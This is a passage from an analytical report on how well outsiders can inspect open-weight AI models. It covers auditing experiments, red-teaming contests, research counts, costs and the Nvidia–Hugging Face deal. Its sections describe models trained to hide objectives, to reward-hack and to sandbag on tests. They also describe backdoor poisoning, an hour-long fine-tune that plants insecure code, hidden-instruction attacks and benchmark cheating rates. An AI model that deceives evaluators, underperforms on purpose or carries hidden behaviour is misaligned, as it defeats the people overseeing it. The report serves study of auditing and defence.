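An inspector who tries 100 times will probably see nothing and report that the model is safe. Checking a repair is even harder. If the developer retrains the model and says the fault now occurs less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident of this. At a rate of one in 10,000, a service that received a million such requests a day would produce 100 harmful answers daily. Someone with the weights can switch off the randomness in a model's answers, so that the same request always gets the same reply, but a small change in wording may then bring the fault back, and nobody can test every wording.

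A model has no faulty line to correct, so outsiders cannot send its developer the kind of small patch they can send Stenberg. A fork also gives less protection. Valkey's developers could continue Redis because they had everything needed to build it. A community could fine-tune the last release of an abandoned open-weight model, but it could not make the next one without the training data, the training code and a great deal of computing power.

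Time may matter most. OpenBSD improved because most of its code stayed the same for years while people kept removing flaws from it. Of the 87 old vulnerabilities that Ozment and Schechter counted, people dealt with only five in the first six months, which is about the time between Moonshot's releases of Kimi K2.5 and K3. Some flaws in models are surely easier to find than those in a carefully audited operating system, since a well-chosen question is enough to reveal them. But inspectors may still be looking for the harder ones after the developer and most users have moved on from the model. Since a new model comes from new training, nobody can be sure which of the old flaws it still has.

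## Experiments: what inspectors find with and without the weights

Experimenters can measure how often inspectors miss a flaw by planting one in an AI model and asking other people, or other AI systems, to find it. Bug records can't provide this measure, because nobody knows how many flaws a real program or model contains. Experimenters can also give some inspectors the weights and others only a chat interface, and compare the results. In most of these experiments, well-designed prompting has found at least as much as examining the model's internals. The weights have helped more when inspectors retrained the model or compared it with an earlier version.

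### Teams of human auditors

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an "auditing game". They trained a language model to exploit weaknesses in the system that scored its answers (reward hacking) and to conceal this objective. Four teams had three days to find the objective, and three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three could study the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the answers.

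The successful teams therefore had two advantages, and the game cannot show how much the weights contributed. Someone who downloads a typical open-weight model, without its training data, has more access than the losing team had but less than the winners. With only four teams, the result may also reflect differences in skill or luck.

All the teams knew that something was wrong with the model, and they had no harmless model to flag by mistake. A later game tested for false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at AISI, studied sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could so that evaluators underestimate its abilities. One group prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits that might look suspicious. A second group of three or four people had to identify which models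 sandbagged.

The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and accusing all three harmless ones of sandbagging. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them.

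The auditors then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also retrain the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored both sandbagging models to full performance, which exposed the one the auditors had missed. But retraining also improved some of the harmless models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. In the end, the auditors judged two of the five models correctly, the same result they would have got by accusing every model.

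Retraining is an advantage of open release because it needs access to the weights, or at least a service that will adjust them on a tester's behalf. It may matter more to a downstream developer than one would expect from the poor score, because the developer can remove the problem without being sure it was there. Taylor and colleagues caution that real sandbagging may be harder to remove than the kind they planted. They also had only one team of auditors, so their results don't give a reliable error rate. The two stages allowed 240 person-hours in total, or 48 for each model, far more than a casual volunteer would give.

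### Comparing tools on many models

Games with human players are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer cannot play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench for AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. It consists of 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia in discussions of policy, and was trained not to disclose it.

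The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. These are some of the average results:

| What the agent had | Looks at or alters activations | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
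| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | No | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus 50 stored test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools were black-box tools that used a second AI model to write many different inputs. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but did slightly worse than ordinary chat on the models with the strongest training against confession. In the hardest group of models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

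Internal tools helped much more in some cases than they did on average. In one set of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by chat alone. It succeeded in eight with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in plain language. But having the model continue varied texts worked in 15. For models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped, while simulated user messages revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

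The agent caused some of the trouble by using its tools badly. In two thirds of the runs where it had to write its own texts for the model to continue, it never tried. Models altered by the honesty tool often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. In another case, sparse autoencoders correctly pointed to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never worked out that the model was faking solutions to impossible coding problems. A more capable agent would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when Anthropic released it in 2025.

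"Black-box" access here also includes more than most customers of a closed model get. Commercial chat services often don't let users have the model continue plain text outside a conversation. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can do this as often as they like, without needing the developer's permission or having the developer change the model during testing. The weights can therefore help even inspectors who don't look at the model's activations.

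Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, made a more direct comparison by controlling what a model would reveal about itself. They trained 720 copies of a small model, with two billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. One task was to decide whether to buy a car from ten facts about it. Some copies explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others:

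| Auditor's information | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and the best white-box tool | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

When the model was truthful, asking it worked slightly better than any white-box tool. When it was silent or misleading, the best white-box tool, which traces how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, added about four or five points. Several others, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit, apparently because they showed which facts the model processed but not which ones determined its answer. The best tool's advantage grew to about ten points when the auditor saw only three decisions, so looking inside the model may be most useful when auditors can run only a few tests.

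Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent try to improve the auditor. The agent ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours, for around $600, and gained only one or two points over the best existing tool. They conclude that larger gains may need substantially new methods.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

These results would be misleading if planted flaws differed much from those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted flaws are easier to find, because brief fine-tuning changes a small, recognisable part of the model. They cite work by Julian Minder and others in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the fine-tuning much better than prompting could. Inspectors need the earlier version of a model to make this comparison, and Moonshot did not publish the base model for Kimi K2.5.

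A planted flaw can also be harder to find than an accidental one, which nobody is trying to hide. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning, and Taylor and colleagues had a team try to fool the auditors. These experiments are therefore better evidence about a dishonest developer or a saboteur than about ordinary mistakes.

The training may damage the test model in other ways too. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the Pando models and found that their general chat quality had dropped to 86% of the original model's. They retrained the models by another method that did less damage. The logit lens, an older white-box tool, tended to improve most at recovering the hidden rule in the models that regained the most general ability. They found a similar pattern in a second collection of 19 models. Some of the poor results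 for white-box tools may therefore come from badly made test models, although the evidence is a correlation, mostly from very small models.

The size of the tested models is another reason for caution, because a tool that works well or badly on a small model may not perform the same on a large one. The Pando models have two billion parameters and most of the others have 70 billion, while Kimi 2.6 has about a trillion.

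The larger gap is that the auditors knew roughly what to look for. In AuditBench, the agent knew there was one behaviour to find, and the scorers knew what it was. Someone who downloads a new model doesn't know how many hidden flaws it has, if any, so they can't tell when to stop looking. Success rates from these experiments measure the second of the four steps, finding a flaw, after the experimenters have arranged for someone to look.

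### How cheaply someone can alter a model

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, showed how easy it is to create a hidden flaw outside the laboratory by altering an open-weight model so that it reliably wrote code with a serious security hole. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, this took about an hour and less than $100, and larger models were easier to alter than small ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that a small, roughly fixed amount of malicious training text can create a backdoor in models of very different sizes, so a big training set offers little protection.

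Digital Trends adds that there are few reliable ways to detect such a change. The auditing games make this plausible, but Paxton-Fear's demonstration measured how easily she could make the change, not how often inspectors would miss it. She has an interest in the subject because she works for Semgrep, which sells tools for finding security flaws in code. Those tools might catch some of the insecure code an altered model writes, even if nobody can find the cause in its weights.

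Open weights do offer one simple defence. A downloader can compute a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the checksum of the developer's official file. This exposes a tampered copy passed off as the original. It doesn't help with a fine-tuned model, which is supposed to differ from the original, or with a backdoor that was already in the weights when the developer released them, the possibility that worried Willison about Qwen.

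Inspectors also need the weights to test how well safeguards survive alteration. According to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale for* (2026), researchers at Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and defeated the safeguards of all of them, through weaknesses that nobody had planted.

### Paying a crowd: the gpt-oss contest

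On 5 August 2025, the day it released gpt-oss, OpenAI opened a contest to find flaws in it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the contest covered the smaller of the two models, gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, so many participants already had the hardware they needed. The prizes totaled $500,000. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, notes that OpenAI wanted "novel" vulnerabilities. The prizes therefore gave participants no reason to repeat known tests or check one another's results.

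The contest drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by MCML, a German research centre whose team finished in the top 20. The prize fund averaged roughly $800 per entry, though most entrants won nothing. Holistic AI (2025), which sells AI governance products, illustrated the signalling motive when it announced in a press release that it was one of ten winning teams and had received $50,000.

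Nils Durner, who received an honourable mention, described some of the other entries in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. His favourite, by Charles Ye and a colleague, used the model's activations to explain why a weakness in its safeguards occurred. The same weakness affected o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Access to the weights helped more with understanding the flaw than with finding it, and the result was useful for a model whose weights outsiders could not examine. Durner reports in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* that the judges praised his own entry for its work on a form of sandbagging in which a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

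Teams published reports of their entries on Kaggle, which hosted the contest, and some included code. Durner later released his exact prompts and settings along with a longer report, which corrected a chart in his entry. The chart had used the wrong baseline, so it showed the change in the wrong direction. The judges had honoured the entry with this mistake in it, so even prize-winning results need to be repeated by someone else.

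Money and a famous model attracted thousands of people to the contest for a few weeks, but that isn't evidence that they would return for the next model or for one from a less famous developer. OpenAI provided the money and chose the model, so this outside scrutiny depended on the developer.

Crowds can also find a great deal without the weights. In the spring of 2025, AISI and the security company Gray Swan offered $171,800 for getting AI agents to misbehave. The organisers did not tell participants which of 22 models they were attacking. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. The organisers had listed 44 harmful behaviours in advance, so there were an average of 1,400 successes per behaviour. The results give plenty of evidence about those behaviours but none about others, although a list does spread volunteers more evenly than letting them choose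 their own topics.

A contest at the DEF CON security conference used a version of OLMo, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants could type their attempts into a website or use AISI's software to run tests automatically. A winner writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found the software a huge help but recalled that a panel of human judges still evaluated each report.

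### AI agents as inspectors

An AI agent can do long, repetitive testing for much less money than a team of auditors. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) measured how well GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, audits other models. They trained eight models to predict the outcomes of stroke patients, then made 24 copies, each with a planted flaw. In one copy, for example, a known risk factor lowered the predicted risk. GPT-6 Astra examined each of the 32 models three times without seeing the weights. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

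Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%, and put it first on its list of problems in 68 of them. For two neural networks, Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights, but this barely improved its description of what the networks computed. These networks are far simpler than language models. They take 25 facts about a patient and return one number, so an agent can test them systematically. Liu and Yang also told Astra which three kinds of problem to look for. A short program they wrote for those three kinds found all 24 flaws.

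Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them, and 60% of those failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something they could not find in the model. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of models without a planted flaw. An inspector who knew that a flaw was present could read just the top of the list, but one who did not know would have to check the list.

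False alarms matter even more when serious flaws are rare. Suppose 20 models in 1,000 have a hidden flaw, and an agent flags 60% of those 20 and 10% of the other 980. It will raise 12 correct alarms and 98 false ones. AuditBench cannot measure how often agents raise false alarms, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the agent may make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

Software audits by AI agents give some idea of what inspection costs. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) tested agents that search for memory errors in Rust code libraries. With detailed guidance, an agent built on an open model cost $0.17 for each defect it found that was not already public, and one built on a closed model cost $0.67. Guidance also made the open model's reports more reliable, with 99 of 133 valid, compared with 27 of 87 without it. But repeated audits of the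 same code often found different defects. Without guidance, the open model's three audits had no new defects in common, so a single audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is free of defects.

Using several different models helps inspectors find more faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an audit of 50 tasks from tests of AI agents. The tasks had 24 known faults, of which the best single model found 13 and five models together found 20, for less than $15 and in under 12 minutes. The researchers then audited 200 tasks from another benchmark and found 114 likely faults. Its maintainers had confirmed some of them and were still reviewing the rest.

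Cheap agents could ease one of the main limits on volunteer effort. In the worked example of Diekmann's game, making inspection ten times cheaper would cut the chance that nobody inspects a popular model from about 20% to about 2%. Agents can also do the dull work that volunteers avoid, such as repeating a test hundreds of times or examining an obscure model. But somebody still has to pay for the agent, and running a very large model is still expensive.

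Checking the results is harder to automate. Liu and Yang suggest that a program should test each of an agent's claims before a person reads it, which works well when the claim is a number. When the inspected system is a language model, somebody must still decide which of its answers are harmful. AuditBench used another language model to judge whether a guess was right, and gave that judge the correct answer. An inspector of a newly released model has no correct answer to check guesses against.

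## Counts: how much inspection released models receive

In the experiments, someone had always agreed to inspect the model. Most released models have no such arrangement, so inspection depends on whether anyone has the time, interest and hardware to do it. Researchers publish a lot of work on open models, but most of it uses them for purposes other than finding flaws. The work that does look for flaws is hard to match to the models people run.

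### What researchers do with the weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study from the Georgetown research centre CSET, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) examined how researchers use eight families of open language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen. Each family had to include a model among the 100 most downloaded on Hugging Face and to have appeared at least four times on the site's performance ranking. For each family, Miller and her colleagues took up to 100 of the most-cited papers from 2019 to 2024 that named it in the title or abstract, and checked whether the work needed the weights. Of 516 different papers, 242 involved work that needed them. For comparison, the study also covered 137 papers that used closed models.

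They found eight kinds of use. Five require the weights: continuing a model's pretraining, compressing it, combining it with other models, measuring how it runs on particular hardware, and modifying it in other ways. Fine-tuning a model and examining its internals usually require the weights too, because closed services offer only limited versions of both. The eighth is prompting, which works on any model, and the researchers who used closed models did almost nothing else.

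Open weights thus allow much more research than a chat interface does, but Miller and colleagues classified what researchers did to a model, not why. Auditors start with a released model and look for what is wrong with it. Most researchers start with a method or a question and need some model to try it on. A team that compresses Llama 3 to fit on a phone will check that it still answers exam questions, but has no particular reason to check whether it still refuses to help someone build a bomb. The team may find a flaw by accident, and its methods may help later auditors, but it would be a mistake to count its paper as an inspection of Llama 3.

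Because the sample is limited to 100 papers per family, it cannot show how unevenly researchers spread their attention among the most popular families, but it is more informative about the less studied ones. For Microsoft's Phi-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-1.5, both popular models from early 2024, the search found only 11 papers each with at least two citations, and only six of each 11 needed the weights. The counts are low partly because papers take months to write and longer to be cited. But Microsoft and Alibaba had both released successors by the end of 2024, so much of the research on these models would have arrived after many users had switched to other models.

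Nearly 90% of the papers that needed weights had an author at a university, and about half had one at a company. Miller and colleagues point out that academics are more likely to publish their work. These figures would not include a downstream developer that tests a model before building on it but does not publish the results.

### Safety papers at three conferences

A separate count covers the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that the conferences had accepted since 2019 and classified 2,328 of them as AI safety research. The share has risen about 25-fold:

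| Year | Safety share of accepted papers | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Most of these papers don't report flaws in released models. The largest groups are interpretability, with 657 papers, and methods of training models to behave well, with 457. The groups closest to inspection are red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), with 286, tests for dangerous capabilities, with 55, and scheming and deception, with 34. These three groups make up 16% of the safety papers. Even a red-teaming paper may be mainly about a new attack, tested on a few familiar models to show that it works. Only three papers had biological risk as their main subject, although some researchers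 may prefer not to publish on it.

The count also leaves out preprints, workshop papers, company blogs and government reports, so it would miss AISI and CAISI's tests of Kimi K3 and the entries to OpenAI's contest. Classifying papers by their abstracts is error-prone as well. The figures show fairly well how fast interest has grown, but they are a poor guide to how many models anyone has audited.

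The counts contain some evidence about dependence on sponsors. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of the specialised safety organisations or funders that the count tracked. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text had one, so most of the growth came from papers without such a link. About 5% of papers (120 of roughly 2,300) credited Open Philanthropy, an American foundation now called Coefficient Giving. No more than ten credited any other single charitable funder. These numbers are too low, because a foundation that pays a nonprofit's general expenses may not appear in the acknowledgements. Still, conference research on safety would probably survive the loss of its largest charitable funder.

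This research is less certain to provide routine inspection. Conferences accept papers for their novelty, and running an existing test on a new model is rarely novel, so the number of safety papers could double again without anyone repeating the standard tests on each release.

### Three million models

Hugging Face holds more than 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). That is about 3,000 models for each of 999 safety papers, but the ratio means little because few people use most of the models. In 2024, Cailean Osborne, Jennifer Ding and Hannah Rose Kirk studied about 348,000 models on the site. More than 70% had no downloads, and 1% accounted for 99% of all downloads.

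If downloads are still that concentrated, about 30,000 models now receive nearly all of them. Giving each one 48 hours of a person's time, as Taylor and colleagues' auditors did, would take 1.44 million hours, or 800 people working full time for a year. The 100 most popular models would take only 4,800 hours, which is less than a year's work for three people. If all 100 were replaced by new models every six months, checking them would take a little over five people working full time. These are minimum figures, because in 48 hours per model the auditors did no better than if they had accused every model. But they suggest that a small team could do a basic check of the most-used models.

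Downloads are a rough measure of use. A bank may download a model once and run it for millions of customers, while an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times. Hugging Face's displayed counts cover only the last 30 days, so Miller and colleagues had to add up monthly readings they had copied from the site. They had no readings for two months of 2024.

Many of the models on the site are fine-tuned versions of a few families, such as Llama and Qwen. This helps inspectors somewhat, because a backdoor or a bias in the original weights may pass to every model built on them, and one good inspection could warn all those users. Inspecting the original weights doesn't show what the fine-tuning changed, though. Dolphin, for example, is a series of other companies' models that a small developer has fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests. Its creator told Fortune (2026) that they would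 be rich if they had a dollar for every download. Popularity apparently brings a project like this little money to pay for an audit.

Nobody seems to keep a list of which widely used models outsiders have examined, and for what. The best-known original releases have probably all had some scrutiny. The Waterloo and FAR.AI researchers, for instance, attacked the safeguards of 21 of the most popular models. But a model that has failed a test of its safeguards may never have been tested for backdoors, and some developers publish no safety results of their own. Fine-tuned versions are therefore likely to be the least examined of the widely used models, and outsiders are least likely to have looked for flaws that a few prompts won't reveal.

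Making the list would take fairly little work. Someone could take the 100 most downloaded models each month, search for published tests of the exact version, and record what each test covered. Volunteers could then use the gaps in the list to decide what to test.

### The price of looking inside

The hardware needed depends mostly on the size of the model. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's H100, a common processor for this work, has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone fill at least thirteen of them. Models of this size generally use only a small part of their parameters for each fragment of text. This reduces the calculation required but not the memory, because the model may use any of the others for the next fragment.

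Retraining needs more memory. In a common method, each parameter takes about 16 bytes: two for the parameter, two for the direction in which to adjust it, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages. Adjusting all trillion parameters takes about 16 terabytes. Another method needs less memory because it freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. Training 10 billion added parameters takes about 160 GB on top of the memory for the frozen model.

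Rental prices vary by provider and contract. The table assumes a round $3 an hour for each processor and leaves out working memory:

| Task on a model with a trillion parameters | Memory | 80 GB processors | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 7 | $504 |
| Run it at 8 bits | 1 TB | 13 | $936 |
| Run it at 16 bits | 2 TB | 25 | $1,800 |
| Retrain 10 billion added parameters, with the rest at 8 bits | 1.16 TB | 15 | $1,080 |
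| Retrain every parameter | 16 TB | 200 | $14,400 |

Some developers publish their weights at 4 bits. If an inspector compresses a model further than the developer did, the compression may hide or create a flaw, so the result is less certain to apply to the version other people run.

Providers usually rent these processors in servers of eight, so an inspector running the model at 8 bits would need two servers. The sixteen processors would leave 280 GB for working memory and cost $1,152 a day, or about $35,000 for 30 days. A $50,000 research grant spent entirely on hardware would pay for 43 days, and the $171,800 that AISI and Gray Swan offered in their contest would pay for 149.

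Storage adds to the cost of studying activations. If a model has 61 layers and each produces 7,000 two-byte numbers for every fragment of text, recording them all takes about 0.85 megabytes per fragment. A million fragments, roughly the length of ten novels, would fill almost as much space as the model itself.

Inspection requires paying for labor as well as hardware. At $75 an hour, the 240 person-hours in Taylor and colleagues' game would cost $18,000, and two weeks on sixteen processors would cost about $16,000. A security company might find the total reasonable for a client's project. A university department may already pay the doctoral students who do the work, so it would need new money only for the hardware.

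These prices apply only to the largest models. Qwen3.8-27B became the most-liked model on Hugging Face in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). At 8 bits, its 27 billion parameters fit on one 80 GB processor, which costs $72 a day at the same rate. Most of the models in Miller and colleagues' sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and they note that such models appeal to researchers with limited computing. Cost therefore does little to explain why nobody has examined a popular small model. Cost matters much more for the biggest open-weight models, which are also the most likely to have dangerous capabilities.

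An inspector who only wants to send prompts can avoid most of the cost by paying a hosting company for each request. But the hosting company then controls the settings, and the inspector cannot see the activations.

Public computing schemes could cover the rest. In the United States, the National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in 2024 to give researchers free access to computers, data and software. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia processors, each with more memory than an 80 GB H100, and sixteen of them would be 0.3% of the machine. Public capacity is large enough for several teams to study the biggest open models, but researchers have to apply for it and compete with those in other sciences. If a committee took two months to approve a project on Kimi K2.5, a third of the time before K3 would have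 passed.

### Who pays for regular testing

Governments pay for some of the most demanding tests. AISI and CAISI have specialist staff and can measure dangers, such as hacking ability, that a vendor may have no paying customer for. Their choice of tests also follows government priorities, which change. Britain's AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The US government renamed its own institute, now CAISI, later that year and included foreign AI systems in its remit. The institutes are therefore more likely to test a Chinese model that might attack computer networks than a model that gives bad advice to depressed teenagers, which other testers may have to examine.

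*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers of models that are not yet public said companies now gave them days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. Thorough security tests were also becoming too expensive because they needed so much computing. Released weights remove the deadline and the usage limit, but the tests still need as much computing, and the inspector has to pay for it.

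Private companies have also begun to test models regularly. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The news site iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate. In one test, the attacker hid instructions in material the model had to process, such as a document, and had 15 attempts to make the model follow them. The attack succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

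If every attempt had an equal and independent chance of success, these results would mean that about one attack in 650 worked on Argon, one in 15 on Kimi and one in six on Nemotron. The real rates would vary, because some attacks are much better than others. Even so, the number of attempts has to appear beside the score, because at one success in 650, an attacker with 450 attempts would have an even chance of getting through.

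On reward hacking, open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models also cheated often. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, while OpenAI's best model cheated in about 1%. A closed service may include filters that bare weights lack. But Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, argued that a firm hosting an open-weight model itself wants to know that the model behaves reasonably "by default", and for that firm testing the bare weights is the right approach.

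The tracker could help reveal growing secrecy if Gray Swan repeats it on new releases and developers don't train their models for the published benchmarks.

Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but its income comes largely from the industry. It has announced $40 million in venture funding and sells testing and protection to AI developers and other firms. It also counts 11 recent safety reports by leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, that cite its work. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven best results on reward hacking. They may simply be better, and nothing suggests that Gray Swan favoured them, but readers can be sure only if outsiders can repeat the tests.

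Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, and Nvidia's model then came last on hidden instructions. This is some evidence that the partnership did not protect Nvidia from an embarrassing result, but it doesn't show what would happen if a large customer threatened to leave. The tracker doesn't depend on grants, but investors will expect a return on their $40 million, so Gray Swan has a reason to maintain it for as long as it attracts AI security business.

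### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Outside scrutiny also depends on people being able to find the weights, and most of them do so on Hugging Face. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, with about $11.9 billion for shareholders and up to $1 billion to retain employees. The sale had not closed by 4 December. EconoTimes reported that the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve.

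In 2025 Hugging Face turned down $500 million from Nvidia, Fortune recounts, because the investment would have made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder and the founders wanted to stay independent. A year later its chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached Nvidia. According to Artificial Studio's *Nvidia bought Hugging Face and promised not to touch it. In writing* (2026), he had decided that open AI needed more money and scale than the company could raise alone. Hugging Face's revenue was about $150 million a year, and Stanciuc (2026) calculates in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that Nvidia offered 86 times that amount. Stanciuc attributes much of the site's popularity to its neutrality among chipmakers and cloud providers. Three of Nvidia's competitors, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, had invested in Hugging Face, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B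 acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026).

Nvidia has made fairly specific promises. Its chief executive, Huang, wrote that the site would stay open to every model builder, that developers could use any cloud and chips they wanted, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware. According to Artificial Studio, the company also committed in a filing with the US securities regulator to let people upload and download the models and datasets of their choice. DW reported that Delangue told CNBC he would run an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team".

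These promises protect access to the weights, which inspectors need most. They don't cover how the site ranks models in a search, which test results appear beside a model, or whether researchers can keep collecting download figures. Nvidia will have an interest in all of these. It says it is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there, and it is in talks to buy or invest further in Reflection AI, another developer of open models. The site could make a result like Nemotron's 94.3% less prominent without removing anything or breaking any of the promises. Huang also wrote that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation on the site, so it may soon have some say in how people test its own models there.

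Morningstar's *Nvidia* acknowledges the possible conflict of interest but says developers are unlikely to leave unless Nvidia starts to favour its own products. Nvidia earns far more from chips than it could from promoting Nemotron, and it sells more chips if people trust open models of every kind. This could lead it to pay for more inspection, since customers who fear hidden flaws may stay with closed services, but it could also make Nvidia reluctant to publicise a flaw that affects open models in general. Shivam, in *AI in 2026*, notes that Google, Microsoft and Meta are developing their own chips, which gives Nvidia another reason to want influence over where developers find their models.

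If the site became less neutral, people who had already downloaded a model would keep their copies, and developers could publish new weights elsewhere, such as on Alibaba's ModelScope. Download histories, discussions and links between a model and its fine-tuned versions would be harder to move. Outsiders need those records to find popular models that nobody has examined.

Regulators could directly help inspectors by making the sale conditional on Hugging Face publishing its download data and displaying outside test results equally for all models. In October the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to harm competitors, according to two unnamed sources cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm collapsed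 in 2022 after similar objections. However, the questions reported so far are about competition, and the department could settle them without considering safety findings.

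## Case reports: what happened to findings that were published

A published finding still has to convince people, and then someone has to act on it. In five cases from 2024 to 2026, all involving released models, others could check disputed claims within days or weeks because they had the weights. Fixes were much rarer than checks. In one case, a weakness that was already public reappeared in the developer's next model.

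### Reflection 70B

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran a small American company that makes a writing assistant, released an open-weight model called Reflection 70B and described it as the world's top open-source model. He said he had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to notice and correct its own mistakes, and he reported scores level with those of leading closed models. Although his claims were about ability rather than safety, the case shows how outsiders can test what a developer says about a model.

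Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran the released weights and could not reproduce the scores. On a broad test of knowledge, the model did worse than the ordinary Llama it was supposed to improve on. Hobbyists on Reddit then compared its weights with those of Llama models. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a model's weights stay close to those of the model it was fine-tuned from. The comparison suggested that this was the older Llama 3.

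Shumer said the upload had gone wrong, and offered some testers a private interface to what he said was the real model. It scored better, but some users concluded from its answers that it was passing their requests to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, denied this. Shumer apologised five days after the release. In October Chaudhary published the data and blamed a bug in his test code for some of the inflated scores.

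Outsiders quickly disproved the false scores because anyone could run the same questions on the same weights, and the answers were either right or wrong. They had much more trouble testing the private interface, where they could not see which model was answering.

### An upload attempt in a sandbox

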